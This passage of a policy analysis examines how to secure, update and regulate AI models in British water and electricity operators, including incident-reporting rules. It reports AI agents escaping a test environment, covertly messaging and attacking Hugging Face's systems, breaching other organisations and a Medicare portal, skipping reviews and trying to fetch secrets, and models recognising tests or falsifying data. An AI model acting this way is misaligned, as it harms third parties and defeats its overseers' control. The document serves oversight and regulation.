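Isolation is still needed for the same reason, but it has to be stronger than before. Traditional network separation is designed to keep attackers out, on the assumption that the component inside isn't looking for a way through. OpenAI says Astra can find previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened the isolation around its models, encrypted saved copies and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job. An operator that gives a very capable agent a sandbox (a restricted computer to work in) should assess the sandbox as if an intruder were already inside.

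Logs remain good evidence of what an agent did, regardless of the reasons stated in its chain of thought, if something other than the agent writes them. David C suggests recording the model's full input, output and tool use, and investigating failed calls, since an attacker usually needs some practice before succeeding.

These controls restrict actions, so they do little about bad advice like the grid assistant's. A control room engineer who follows that advice already has the privileges to carry it out.

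The table applies to a large language model in an operator's service. Several verdicts would be milder for the dosing model, which is small and reads only numbers.

| Security principle | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review a component for hidden functions | Fails | Nobody can read behaviour from the weights, and interpretability can't yet show that a backdoor is absent |
| Separate instructions from data | Fails inside the model | The model processes both as one stream of text; ordinary code outside it can still separate permissions |
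| Find the flaw and patch it | Fails for prompt injection | Training lowers the success rate, but attackers can rephrase |
| Trust that tested behaviour predicts behaviour in use | Weakens | Models sometimes recognise tests; replaying real work helps |
| Test with simulated attacks | Weakens | Results depend on the attacker's ability and go out of date as attackers improve |
| Check where components come from | Weakens | A signature proves which file the developer released, but not what the model learned |
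| Give each component the least privilege it needs | Holds for actions | The limit works whatever the model tries to do, but it doesn't cover advice to people |
| Isolate critical systems | Holds, at a higher standard | The barrier must also withstand a capable agent on the inside |
| Keep logs | Holds for actions | A separate program can record what the agent did; the model's stated reasons are less reliable |

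## Model updates and shared suppliers

A test result describes the version of a model that engineers tested. The water company can keep its model's 5,000 weights on its own server and run that version until it decides to replace it. The electricity network company rents its model from the California developer, which decides when to release new versions and retire old ones.

Security engineers manage change through configuration control. An organisation records a baseline of the exact equipment, software versions and settings it has approved. Anyone who wants to change the baseline submits a proposal, a colleague reviews and tests the change before use, and the record shows who approved it and how to reverse it. The North American grid standard CIP-010 gives a utility 30 days to update its baseline after a change and requires it to check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least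 every 35 days. The CAF's outcome on secure configuration (B4.b) sets fewer deadlines but relies on the same idea. A grade from March is still useful in October if the system is unchanged or the records show what has changed since the assessment.

### How long an assessment lasts

If a company has one assessment a year and its model changes every eight weeks, the assessed version runs for

$$\frac{8}{52} \approx 15\%$$

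of the year. That assumes the assessor finishes on the day the version goes into service. If she needs three weeks with the live system, only five weeks of assessed operation remain, or just under 10 per cent. To cover every version, the company would need six or seven assessments a year.

Anthropic, one large developer, currently seems to release a new Opus model about every eight weeks. Its *Model deprecations* gives the earliest date each active model could be retired, apparently one year after release. Those dates imply that Anthropic released five Opus models between 5 February and 22 September 2026, on average 57 days apart.

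Customers can usually keep using a particular model version by naming it in their requests, which is called pinning, until the developer retires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. It gave exactly 60 for Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that the model would retire on 22 January. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI is giving GPT-4.1 only three months, ending on 14 January 2027, although it appears to be an ordinary general model.

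Sixty days may be plenty for a software company, but the network company might forbid changes to control room tools from November to February, when storms are most likely. Both January retirements would happen during that period, so the network company would have to break its own rule or spend the rest of the winter without the tool.

A customer that buys access to a model through another company also depends on that company's timetable for upgrading and retiring models. Snowflake, a data platform, scheduled Claude Opus 4 for removal on 1 May 2026 (Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*), 45 days before Anthropic retired it. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, normally gives 14 days' notice but may adjust this for Anthropic and OpenAI models. Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for some GPT-4o customers from 9 March 2026, three weeks before the old model's retirement, according to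 *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* by the tracking service Change Radar. Under configuration control, customers usually review a change before it takes effect, but they review an automatic upgrade afterwards.

### Changes behind the same name

A new version of a model can behave differently in ways its name does not indicate. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about the level expected from guessing. The share of its code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A programmer could easily delete the marks, but software that passed the answer straight to another program would have failed.

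Those models are long out of date, and changes can also improve a model's behavior. For instance, GPT-6 Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in Apollo's tests. Even so, an assessor with extensive evidence about Sol would have learned little from it about Astra.

A model's behaviour can also change while its version stays the same. In August 2025 a routing fault at Anthropic sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, it misrouted 16 per cent of the model's requests. Two other faults degraded answers in the same period. The weights had not changed, and Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting. A month earlier, after an update to its instructions, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause.

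So the baseline for the network company's repair-list agent has to include its instructions, tools, permissions and data sources. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that firms using frontier models for cyber defence told British financial regulators that their results depended less on the model than on the software and controls around it. Giving the agent a new tool that texts repair crews could matter more than replacing its model.

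Suppliers can remove even small settings that operators use. For example, operators sometimes lower the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, to get more repeatable answers. Anthropic removed this setting in the October 2026 version of its API, which now returns an error for any request that uses it.

Fine-tuning gives a company a model that nobody else has tested. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. A company that tested the model only on its own task would miss this. The fine-tuned version also depends on the developer's base model. If the network company had fine-tuned GPT-4.1, its version would shut down with the base model on 14 January. OpenAI stops accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs from the last customers still using the service on 6 January, so the company would have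 to train a replacement before then or find another method.

### Pinning, retesting and planned changes

Pinning is the simplest remedy. If the network company pins a model on its release date and the model stays available for at least a year, a single assessment can cover most of that year. But the company also keeps the old model's weaknesses. For example, if it stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol to preserve its assessment, it would be more vulnerable to prompt injection than with Astra. The CAF supports both pinning and updating, because B4.b favours a stable baseline and B4.d favours fixing vulnerabilities quickly.

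Only a company that runs the weights itself can pin the whole system. It can record a digital fingerprint of the weights file and control the serving software, but it also becomes responsible for maintaining and securing both.

Automatic regression tests make it easier to switch to a new model version. The network company replays a fixed set of old fault reports through the current and proposed versions and compares the answers. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both models before switching.

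Suppose the old version gets 20 of 1,000 reports wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, with ten errors in common. The new version has fixed ten mistakes and introduced 20. If the two were equally good overall, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in ten, so the totals don't establish that the new version is worse. But engineers need only an afternoon to read the 30 reports that just one version got wrong, and they might find that all 20 new mistakes concern underground cables. That pattern would matter more than the overall error rate, because control room staff have learned where the old version goes wrong and would not expect mistakes there.

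A company also needs rules about which changes require more than an automatic test. For the repair-list agent, they might look like this:

| Change | Who makes it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the agent's instructions | Operator | Rerun the regression tests |
| New tool, data source or permission | Operator | Reassess the damage the agent could do, then rerun the tests |
| Fine-tuning | Operator | Treat the result as a new model |
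| New model version | Developer | Rerun the tests, repeat the simulated attacks and tell the assessor |
| New filters or serving software behind the same name | Developer | Run a short fixed test every day and investigate any shift |

The last row is the weakest because the company may learn of the change only from its effects, which a short test can easily miss.

Medical device regulators have a more developed approach. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to describe the planned modifications, provide a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk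 system that continues to learn don't trigger another assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one.

The dosing model suits such a plan. The water company could propose to retrain it every autumn on the past year's records, keeping the same inputs and limits in the controller. A new version would go into service only if its errors stayed below a stated maximum in every season and it did no worse than the old version on storms. If the Drinking Water Inspectorate accepted the plan, the company could retrain the model each year without a new assessment.

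The network company could write only part of the plan. It can specify in advance which tests a new version must pass, but it can't describe the modification, because the developer chooses that and may not disclose it. A regulator would have to rely almost entirely on the tests, which can miss hidden triggers and can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. The regulator could have more confidence in an assessment of the ordinary program that limits what the agent can do to the repair list. That program stays the same when the model changes, so the assessment can remain valid for years.

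### Two systems with one cause of failure

An operator that distrusts one supplier's model might install a second system as a backup. If each system fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Safety engineers rarely assume this. They estimate the share of each system's failures that come from a cause common to both, usually written β, and calculate

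$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With *p* at 0.001 and β at 10 per cent, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. Both systems therefore fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times more often than the simple calculation suggests. Adding a third system with the same common cause would barely help. Cutting β from 10 to 1 per cent would reduce joint failures nearly as much as making both systems ten times more reliable.

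Two AI products can easily share a base model without the customer knowing. The network company might buy fault-diagnosis software from one British firm and a backup from another, not knowing that both products use the California developer's model. If half of each product's failures were outages of that model, both would be down at the same time about once in 2,000 uses. A bad update to the model, its retirement or a poisoned training document could also affect both.

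Separate development reduces shared failures, but less than people tend to expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked independently from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed. The versions clearly did not fail independently, but the tenfold difference may not hold for other software because the experiment used a single small program.

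Some inputs are simply harder than others. If θ is the chance that a separately built system fails on a given input, and *p* is its average over all inputs, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. A model that misdiagnoses 40 per cent of the hardest fifth of fault reports and 2.5 per cent of the rest is wrong on 10 per cent overall. Two such models, built with nothing in common, would both be wrong on 3.25 per cent of reports, rather than the 1 per cent expected if all reports were equally difficult.

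Developers train language models on much of the same public text, so difficult questions may not be the only reason different models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more similar as models improved. Both studies predate the current models, which may differ.

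A second model can still be useful. If the network company called an engineer whenever two models disagreed, it would miss only the reports on which both gave the same wrong diagnosis. Using the 60 per cent figure, it would miss about 2 per cent of all reports, compared with 10 per cent for one model alone. But if the company assumed that the models erred independently and chose at random among three wrong answers, it would expect to miss only 0.33 per cent, about a sixth as many.

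A backup model from a different developer helps much more with outages, provided the company has assessed that model too. The best backup is usually a method that doesn't use AI, such as the water company's old dosing rule or a manual procedure that staff still practise.

### What a supplier will disclose

To find a shared base model, an operator needs to know what is inside the products it buys. Software suppliers increasingly provide a bill of materials, a list of a program's components and their versions. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. A useful list for the fault-diagnosis software would name the base model and version, the fine-tuning data, the tools, the documents the software searches and the company that hosts it. The operator could then see that the main product and the backup use the same model, but not what either had learned,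 and the list would be out of date after the next unannounced change.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them and to publish a summary of the training content. The summary is too general to help anyone find a poisoned document. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a statement by the EU's three financial supervisors (the European Supervisory Authorities), encourages financial firms to list AI components in their inventories and to check that backups don't share the risks of the main systems. It adds that annual compliance checks may no longer be enough. Its examples of possible actions don't create new legal requirements.

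The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to obtain certain contract terms from technology suppliers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists incident notification, audit and inspection rights, control over subcontractors, and the right to terminate and recover data. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also take part in penetration tests. The NIS Regulations give the network company no comparable list of terms to require from a supplier.

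Legal backing for contract terms doesn't guarantee that suppliers will agree to them. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* predicts that audit rights, exit terms and subcontracting controls will remain difficult to secure from suppliers that sell one standard service to everybody. A standard audit clause also suits a model poorly. It might let an auditor inspect the developer's access records and change procedures, but the network company mainly needs enough notice to finish its own reassessment before the model changes, a period when both versions are available, and a warning when filters or serving software change. It may be able to buy some of this. OpenAI says customers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date.

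### Direct oversight in finance

Financial regulators have gone further and begun to oversee some suppliers themselves. Banks and insurers have good reason to want this, because about 29 per cent of the 3,383 major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported in 2025 began with a third-party provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. In Britain, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that third-party AI reaches 53 per cent of high-materiality systems at financial firms, according to Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

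| | UK critical third parties | EU critical providers under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | The three European Supervisory Authorities |
| Designated so far | Nine: four in July 2026 and five in November | 19, in November 2025 |
| What oversight covers | Resilience of systemic services to UK finance | Risk management and governance behind services to EU finance |
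| Main powers | Regulators set and enforce rules on the supplier, including tests, self-assessments and incident reports | Overseers examine the supplier and make recommendations; national authorities can make financial firms stop using it |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

The UK's first four critical third parties were the cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus Oracle. The next five were BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU's 19 also include Amazon, Google and Microsoft companies, alongside data centre and telecoms firms (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025, *List of designated CTPPs*). Google trains frontier models, but its designated company is the European cloud business, so whether either list includes an AI developer depends on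 how one counts Google. Whether oversight reaches a Gemini model would depend on which services the regulators treat as critical.

Pressure to add the specialist AI companies is growing. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026)). After the cloud designations in July, the committee took a milder position, saying the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use expanded, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. A supervisor at Ireland's central bank thinks it is only a matter of time before an AI company is added to the EU list, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*, which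 relays a report by Channel NewsAsia.

Direct oversight can reveal that many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single customer could see. Before choosing which 19 suppliers to oversee, the EU supervisors collected financial firms' registers of their technology contracts (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025). They could use such registers to notice if forty banks had chosen the same model as their backup. The NIS Regulations don't require operators to file an equivalent register, so an energy regulator would have to ask each company for this information.

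But both regimes aim mainly at continuity. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* limits oversight to the resilience of the services a supplier provides to financial firms. If a developer replaced a model on schedule and the API never went down, the service would look resilient even if the new version misread fault reports. An overseer could treat a harmful change in behaviour as a disruption, though its rules would need to say so. It could also press a developer for six months' notice on every model used in a critical service, which a bank or a water company would struggle to win alone.

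Customers remain responsible for managing supplier risk under both regimes, even when the supplier is designated. TLT warns that designated suppliers may use regulators' scrutiny as a reason to refuse customers' audits.

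## Reporting and investigating incidents that have no attacker

Suppose the electricity network company lets its repair-list agent close duplicate fault reports. One stormy night, the agent mistakes 40 genuine reports for duplicates and closes them, leaving 900 homes without power for nine hours longer than they should be. No attacker was involved. The agent used its own login, stayed within its permissions and left normal-looking logs. The company has to decide whether to tell a regulator, and someone may later have to find out why the agent closed the reports.

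Legislators wrote the rules on reporting cyber incidents mostly with intruders in mind, but some of the wording is broad enough to cover incidents caused by a company's own AI.

### Two tests and a deadline

Under the NIS Regulations, an operator must report an incident that has a significant impact on the continuity of the essential service, judged by the number of users affected, the duration and the area. An incident is an event that has an actual adverse effect on the security of network and information systems. The operator must report it within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

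The agent's mistake probably passes the first test. The Regulations define security as the ability of systems to resist "any action" that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. This definition doesn't require an attacker, although "resist" suggests one, and 40 false closures damage the integrity of the repair list. The company could argue that the list kept its integrity because it recorded exactly what an authorised user entered, as it would if a clerk had made the same mistake.

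The case fails the second test. Nine hours for 900 homes is 8,100 home-hours, which is miserable for the residents but small for an electricity network. The company would probably not have to report it.

The Bill, as introduced, widens both tests. An incident would include any event that affects, or could affect, the operation or security of a system, and the company would have to consider likely as well as actual impact. It would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller one within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes this as a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, a common shorthand for a duty that also covers incidents with no attacker.

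Other regimes set different triggers and deadlines:

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline after becoming aware | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS Regulations now | Operators; some digital providers | Significant impact on continuity (for digital providers, substantial impact on the service) | 72 hours | Sector regulator, or the Information Commissioner for digital providers |
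| The Bill | Also data centres and managed service providers | Significant impact, actual or likely | 24 hours, then 72 | Regulator, with a copy to the NCSC |
| EU NIS2 | Regulated companies and public bodies | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | 24 hours, then 72; final report a month later | National authority or response team |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office |
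| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | State government |
| Australia, critical infrastructure | Those responsible for critical assets | Unauthorised access, modification or impairment | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Australian Signals Directorate |
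| NERC CIP-008 | North American grid utilities | Malicious act or suspicious event | 1 hour for a compromise; end of the next day for an attempt | Industry information centre and US government |

The Australian and North American definitions would be hard to apply for an operator whose own agent misbehaved. In Australia, the operator would have to decide whether an agent using its assigned login had "unauthorised" access. A North American utility would have to classify the agent's action as malicious or suspicious, but an action such as closing a duplicate report is neither. NIS2 handles this better because a company must state in its 24-hour warning whether it suspects a malicious act, and it can answer "no".

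### Reporting the effect or the cause

A reporting rule based on the size of an incident can miss a small failure that is about to happen in many other places. In its evidence to MPs in January, PauseAI UK describes an operator whose learned system fails in an unexpected way. The operator classifies the incident by the disruption it caused, nobody recognises that the failure is a new kind, and it happens again wherever the same model is in use.

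PauseAI UK proposed that one sign of a significant incident should be that it involves a learned system and a kind of failure not previously seen in that sector, even if someone prevented the harm. The incident report would identify the system and its part in the incident. The NCSC's response team would then have 72 hours to pass the technical information to the AI Security Institute, which would look for patterns across sectors. The Bill as introduced had no provision for passing this information to the institute.

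An operator can't easily know whether a failure has happened to anyone else. PauseAI UK suggested that regulators keep a shared register of known failures and that operators report when in doubt. That seems workable, although the first year would probably bring many reports of failures that turned out to be common. PauseAI UK is a campaign group with its own reasons for wanting a long list of failures on record, but it is right about this gap in what operators know.

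The minister had rejected a related idea on 5 February, when the Commons committee debated amendments on AI and reporting. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, he said that the Bill doesn't single out any risk factor for reporting, and that adding AI would give "undue priority" to one source of risk. He called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and said the government was addressing AI risks mainly at the point of use. The MP withdrew the amendment.

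His argument works for deciding whether an operator must report, since a power cut affects a household the same way whatever the cause. It works less well for deciding what the report should contain. A field for recording whether a learned component was involved, and which version, would take the operator a minute to fill in and would not give AI priority over floods.

The reports would also go to different sector regulators if the same model misled a water company and an electricity company. According to Mondaq's explainer, Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, partly to reduce fragmentation, but the government rejected having a single regulator. Under the Bill, the NCSC would get copies of both reports, which would solve much of the problem if someone there read them together.

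### The clause on AI agents

On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that ministers were now considering how the Bill could cover "AI cyber and loss of control risks", including how to identify and report near misses and share lessons from AI incidents. He also announced that officials were planning, with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, how the government would respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

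The Lords agreed a government clause on AI agents on 26 October. According to Miller, it would let officials collect information about an incident that results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Smith says ministers would have wide discretion over when to inspect an AI company or test its platform, and could also order developers to test their own models and sanction any that refused. Regulations will supply the definitions.

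Miller's main objection is that "you can't lose oversight you never had". If the network company logged every closure and had an engineer check a sample each hour, it lost oversight on the storm night, when those checks failed. If it switched the agent on in May and never checked it again, it could argue that it had no oversight to lose. On that reading, the clause would cover a company only if it had set up oversight. The regulations could fix this by defining "loss" to include a failure to establish oversight.

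The trigger also fits badly when an agent follows instructions. In the scenario from ASD's ACSC, an insider who is an authorised user asks a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does so. The organisation suffers harm, but whether it lost control of the agent or of the employee is a legal question.

Officials may need the logs to find out whether loss of control caused an incident, so letting them demand the logs only after they have established the cause would be too late. Reasonable suspicion would be a more practical threshold. Officials also need to know that the incident happened. A power to ask questions doesn't help if the network company doesn't have to report its 8,100 home-hours and nobody else notices.

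Smith objects to how much ministers can decide for themselves and to how late Parliament saw the clause. Parliament can normally approve or reject regulations but not amend them, so a badly drafted definition of "AI agent" could be hard to correct. Narayan said ministers would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. There is a decent argument for leaving the definitions to regulations, because developers release new models every couple of months and a statute takes more than a year. That argument is much weaker for the limits on inspecting a company, which Parliament could have settled in the clause.

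Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of an incident the clause would capture. According to Miller, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. The obvious example was the attack on Hugging Face, which Miller says is widely seen as the reason for the clause. The minister may have been cautious, but the government may also be unsure whether that attack would count, because it came out of a developer's test and hit a company that is not a British operator.

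### Near misses

Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitored its own agents and found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and bringing in unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions were buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. Miller says that under the Bill, a company would report such an event voluntarily, if at all, because no harm followed.

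The Bill's wider wording changes little here. An attempt that the defences have stopped may have been "capable of" an adverse effect, but it is over, so it's hard to call a significant impact likely. NIS2 has the same gap, because it defines near misses but leaves companies to report them voluntarily.

A hypothetical example shows how leaving out near misses could delay a regulator in spotting a pattern. Suppose 30 operators run agents on the same model, each sees one out-of-bounds action a month, and one action in 300 causes a disruption big enough to report. Together the operators would see 360 of these actions a year but file an average of only 1.2 reports. If the regulator needs three reports to suspect a pattern, it would wait two and a half years, during which a developer that releases a model every 57 days would release 16. If operators also reported near misses, the regulator would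 have three reports in about three days.

However, a loose definition could hide that pattern among too many reports. One Australian operator's monitoring of unapproved AI tools flagged more than 1,300 events in a month. Those were not agent failures, but 30 operators reporting at that rate would send more than 39,000 reports a month, and no regulator would read them. A narrower duty might cover only attempts that were stopped by something outside the agent and would have been reportable if they had succeeded. Under that duty, the HelmGuard attempt might be reportable if it had happened at a water company, but an agent skipping a code review usually would not be.

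The NERC standard already requires reports of failed attempts to compromise important grid systems, and aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses for decades. Airlines know what their aircraft did, but a company that doesn't monitor its agents would have no near misses to report and could look safer than HelmGuard.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left the test environment and compromised live systems at Hugging Face, according to the summary of OpenAI's disclosure in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Mondaq also reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

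OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack for at least four days, apparently without knowing its source.

In Britain, Hugging Face would have had to report the incident, assuming it counts as a cloud provider to British customers and the impact on its service was substantial. If its staff understood this on 13 July, it had until 16 July to tell the Information Commissioner. The Bill would have required a first notice by 14 July. OpenAI would not have had to report under the current rules or the Bill, because operators and providers report harm to the systems behind their own services, and the agents harmed somebody else's systems from a test environment that no customer relied on.

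The EU's rules come closer to covering the developer. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to tell the AI Office within five days about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law, but it doesn't mention cyberattacks. A company that hadn't signed the code could therefore dispute that it had to report, and it might also argue that a model still in testing wasn't on the market. Hugging Face would have had to give a warning within 24 hours under NIS2, but its European base is in Paris and France had not yet passed its NIS2 law.

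California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which this attack doesn't appear to have caused. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This definition excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could claim that exclusion, but it may not apply, because the test was of hacking, not of evading OpenAI's own monitoring. If the agents' hidden exchanges counted as deception, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

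All these deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq, Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the tests, rather than to a deliberate attempt by the models to escape. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says the tests dated back to April. No deadline had passed in the meantime, because Anthropic didn't know about the breaches. The AI Security Institute's research suggests that more capable models may "cheat" (break a task's rules or stray outside its scope) in ways that are harder to detect. If so, a duty to report incidents without a duty to look for them would capture less each year.

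### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed files linked to an old data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of it in September. An Australian government portal is not subject to British, European or Californian regulators, so it is more useful to consider the same event at a similar portal in each of those places.

The British NIS sectors include health care but not government administration in general, so a department's old data portal would probably fall outside both the current Regulations and the Bill. If the files put people's personal data at risk, the department would have 72 hours under data protection law to tell the Information Commissioner. In the EU, central government bodies fall under NIS2, so the portal's owner would have to send a warning within 24 hours if the incident was significant, and a data protection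 report within 72 hours if the files contained personal data.

But the owner of the affected system has to notice the incident first. Hugging Face had staff watching a live service, but if an agent opens files on an old portal and damages nothing, the owner may see only ordinary traffic. The developer may then be the only one with a record of what happened, which is a strong reason to put a reporting duty on developers. The UK currently has no such duty. According to ITPro, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, recently called for developers to be "quick to report incidents", as one of four guardrails he wants other countries to accept.

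The EU's code would have given OpenAI five days to report the access if it amounted to a serious breach. If its staff had known by 30 June, the deadline would have been 5 July, about two months before anything became public. Whether reading old files counts as "serious" would depend on their contents. OpenAI could also argue that an incident in Australia is outside the AI Office's remit, although the risk came from a model that it sells in Europe. California would probably have required no report, since nobody suffered physical harm and an agent that opens the wrong files has not necessarily deceived its developer.

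Britain's clause could allow officials to question the developer about a similar event in Britain, if the regulations let them act when the victim isn't a regulated operator. They could then share some of what they learned. Telecompaper reports that the government is restricting international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That would leave out Japan and South Korea, where operators may well use the same models.

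### A dosing error at the water company

The water company's chlorine model can fail in two ways that lead to very different reports. Suppose a storm arrives and the model outputs a dose of 0.8 mg/L, the lowest permitted, when the water will use up 0.9 mg/L.

In the first version, the separate analyser detects the missing chlorine and the controller closes the outlet. The tanks run low, and 150,000 people have no water for six hours. In the second, silt has fouled the analyser so that it reads too high. The outlet stays open and the works sends out water with no disinfectant for six hours. The water supply is not interrupted, but 300 people become ill over the following week.

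The first version counts as 900,000 person-hours of disruption and the second as none. If a bad dose counts as an incident at all, the company would almost certainly have to report the first version to the Drinking Water Inspectorate within 72 hours. A rule based on continuity therefore covers the first failure, in which the protection worked, but may not cover the second, which made people ill.

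But the essential service in the Regulations is the supply of *potable* water, so the company wasn't providing it for six hours, even though the taps ran. An inspector would probably take that view. The company's better defence is that its computers worked properly. The current definition requires an adverse effect on the security of a system, and nothing interfered with the model, which did what its training had led it to do. The Bill's reference to a system's operation would make that defence harder, because the system's purpose is dosing.

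The Inspectorate would hear about the second version anyway, because water companies must notify it promptly of events that affect water quality. But that report would be about bacteria and boil-water notices, and might not mention that a model set the dose. The NCSC wouldn't receive a copy, though it would if the incident were reported under the Bill. The clause on AI agents is unlikely to cover the dosing model, which outputs a number and doesn't choose a series of actions.

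In the EU, harm to other people is enough to make an incident significant under NIS2, so the water company would owe the 24-hour warning if it accepted that a wrong dose compromised the integrity of its service. If the dosing model counted as a high-risk system, the AI Act would in principle require the company, as the model's provider, to report serious harm to health within 15 days, or a death within ten. This depends on the high-risk duties that begin in December 2027, and the Act exempts some companies that already report under an equivalent law. California's law would not apply, because a 5,000-weight model is not a frontier model.

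| Case | UK now | UK under the Bill | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, if it is a cloud provider: Information Commissioner, 72 hours. OpenAI: no report | Hugging Face: first notice in 24 hours. OpenAI: no report | OpenAI: AI Office, 5 days under the code. Hugging Face: 24 hours, once national law is in force | OpenAI: Office of Emergency Services, 15 days, if the agents deceived it |
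| A portal like Medicare's | Portal's owner: Information Commissioner, 72 hours, if personal data is at risk | Same | Owner: national authority, 24 hours. OpenAI: AI Office, 5 days, if the breach is serious | Probably no report |
| Dosing error, unsafe water | Water company: Inspectorate, promptly, under water quality rules. A NIS report is arguable | NIS report more likely: 24 hours, then 72 | Water company: national authority, 24 hours | No report |

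### What investigators need

A report starts an investigation, and the investigator depends on what somebody thought to keep. For the 40 closed fault reports, she would want:

- the full input to the model at each step, including the company's instructions, the fault reports and anything the agent looked up;
- every output and tool call, with the time and the result, from a program the agent can't edit;
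- the model version, its settings and any filters the developer had in place that night;
- the agent's permissions at the time, and who had last changed them;
- a record of any alerts, and of what the staff on duty did about them.

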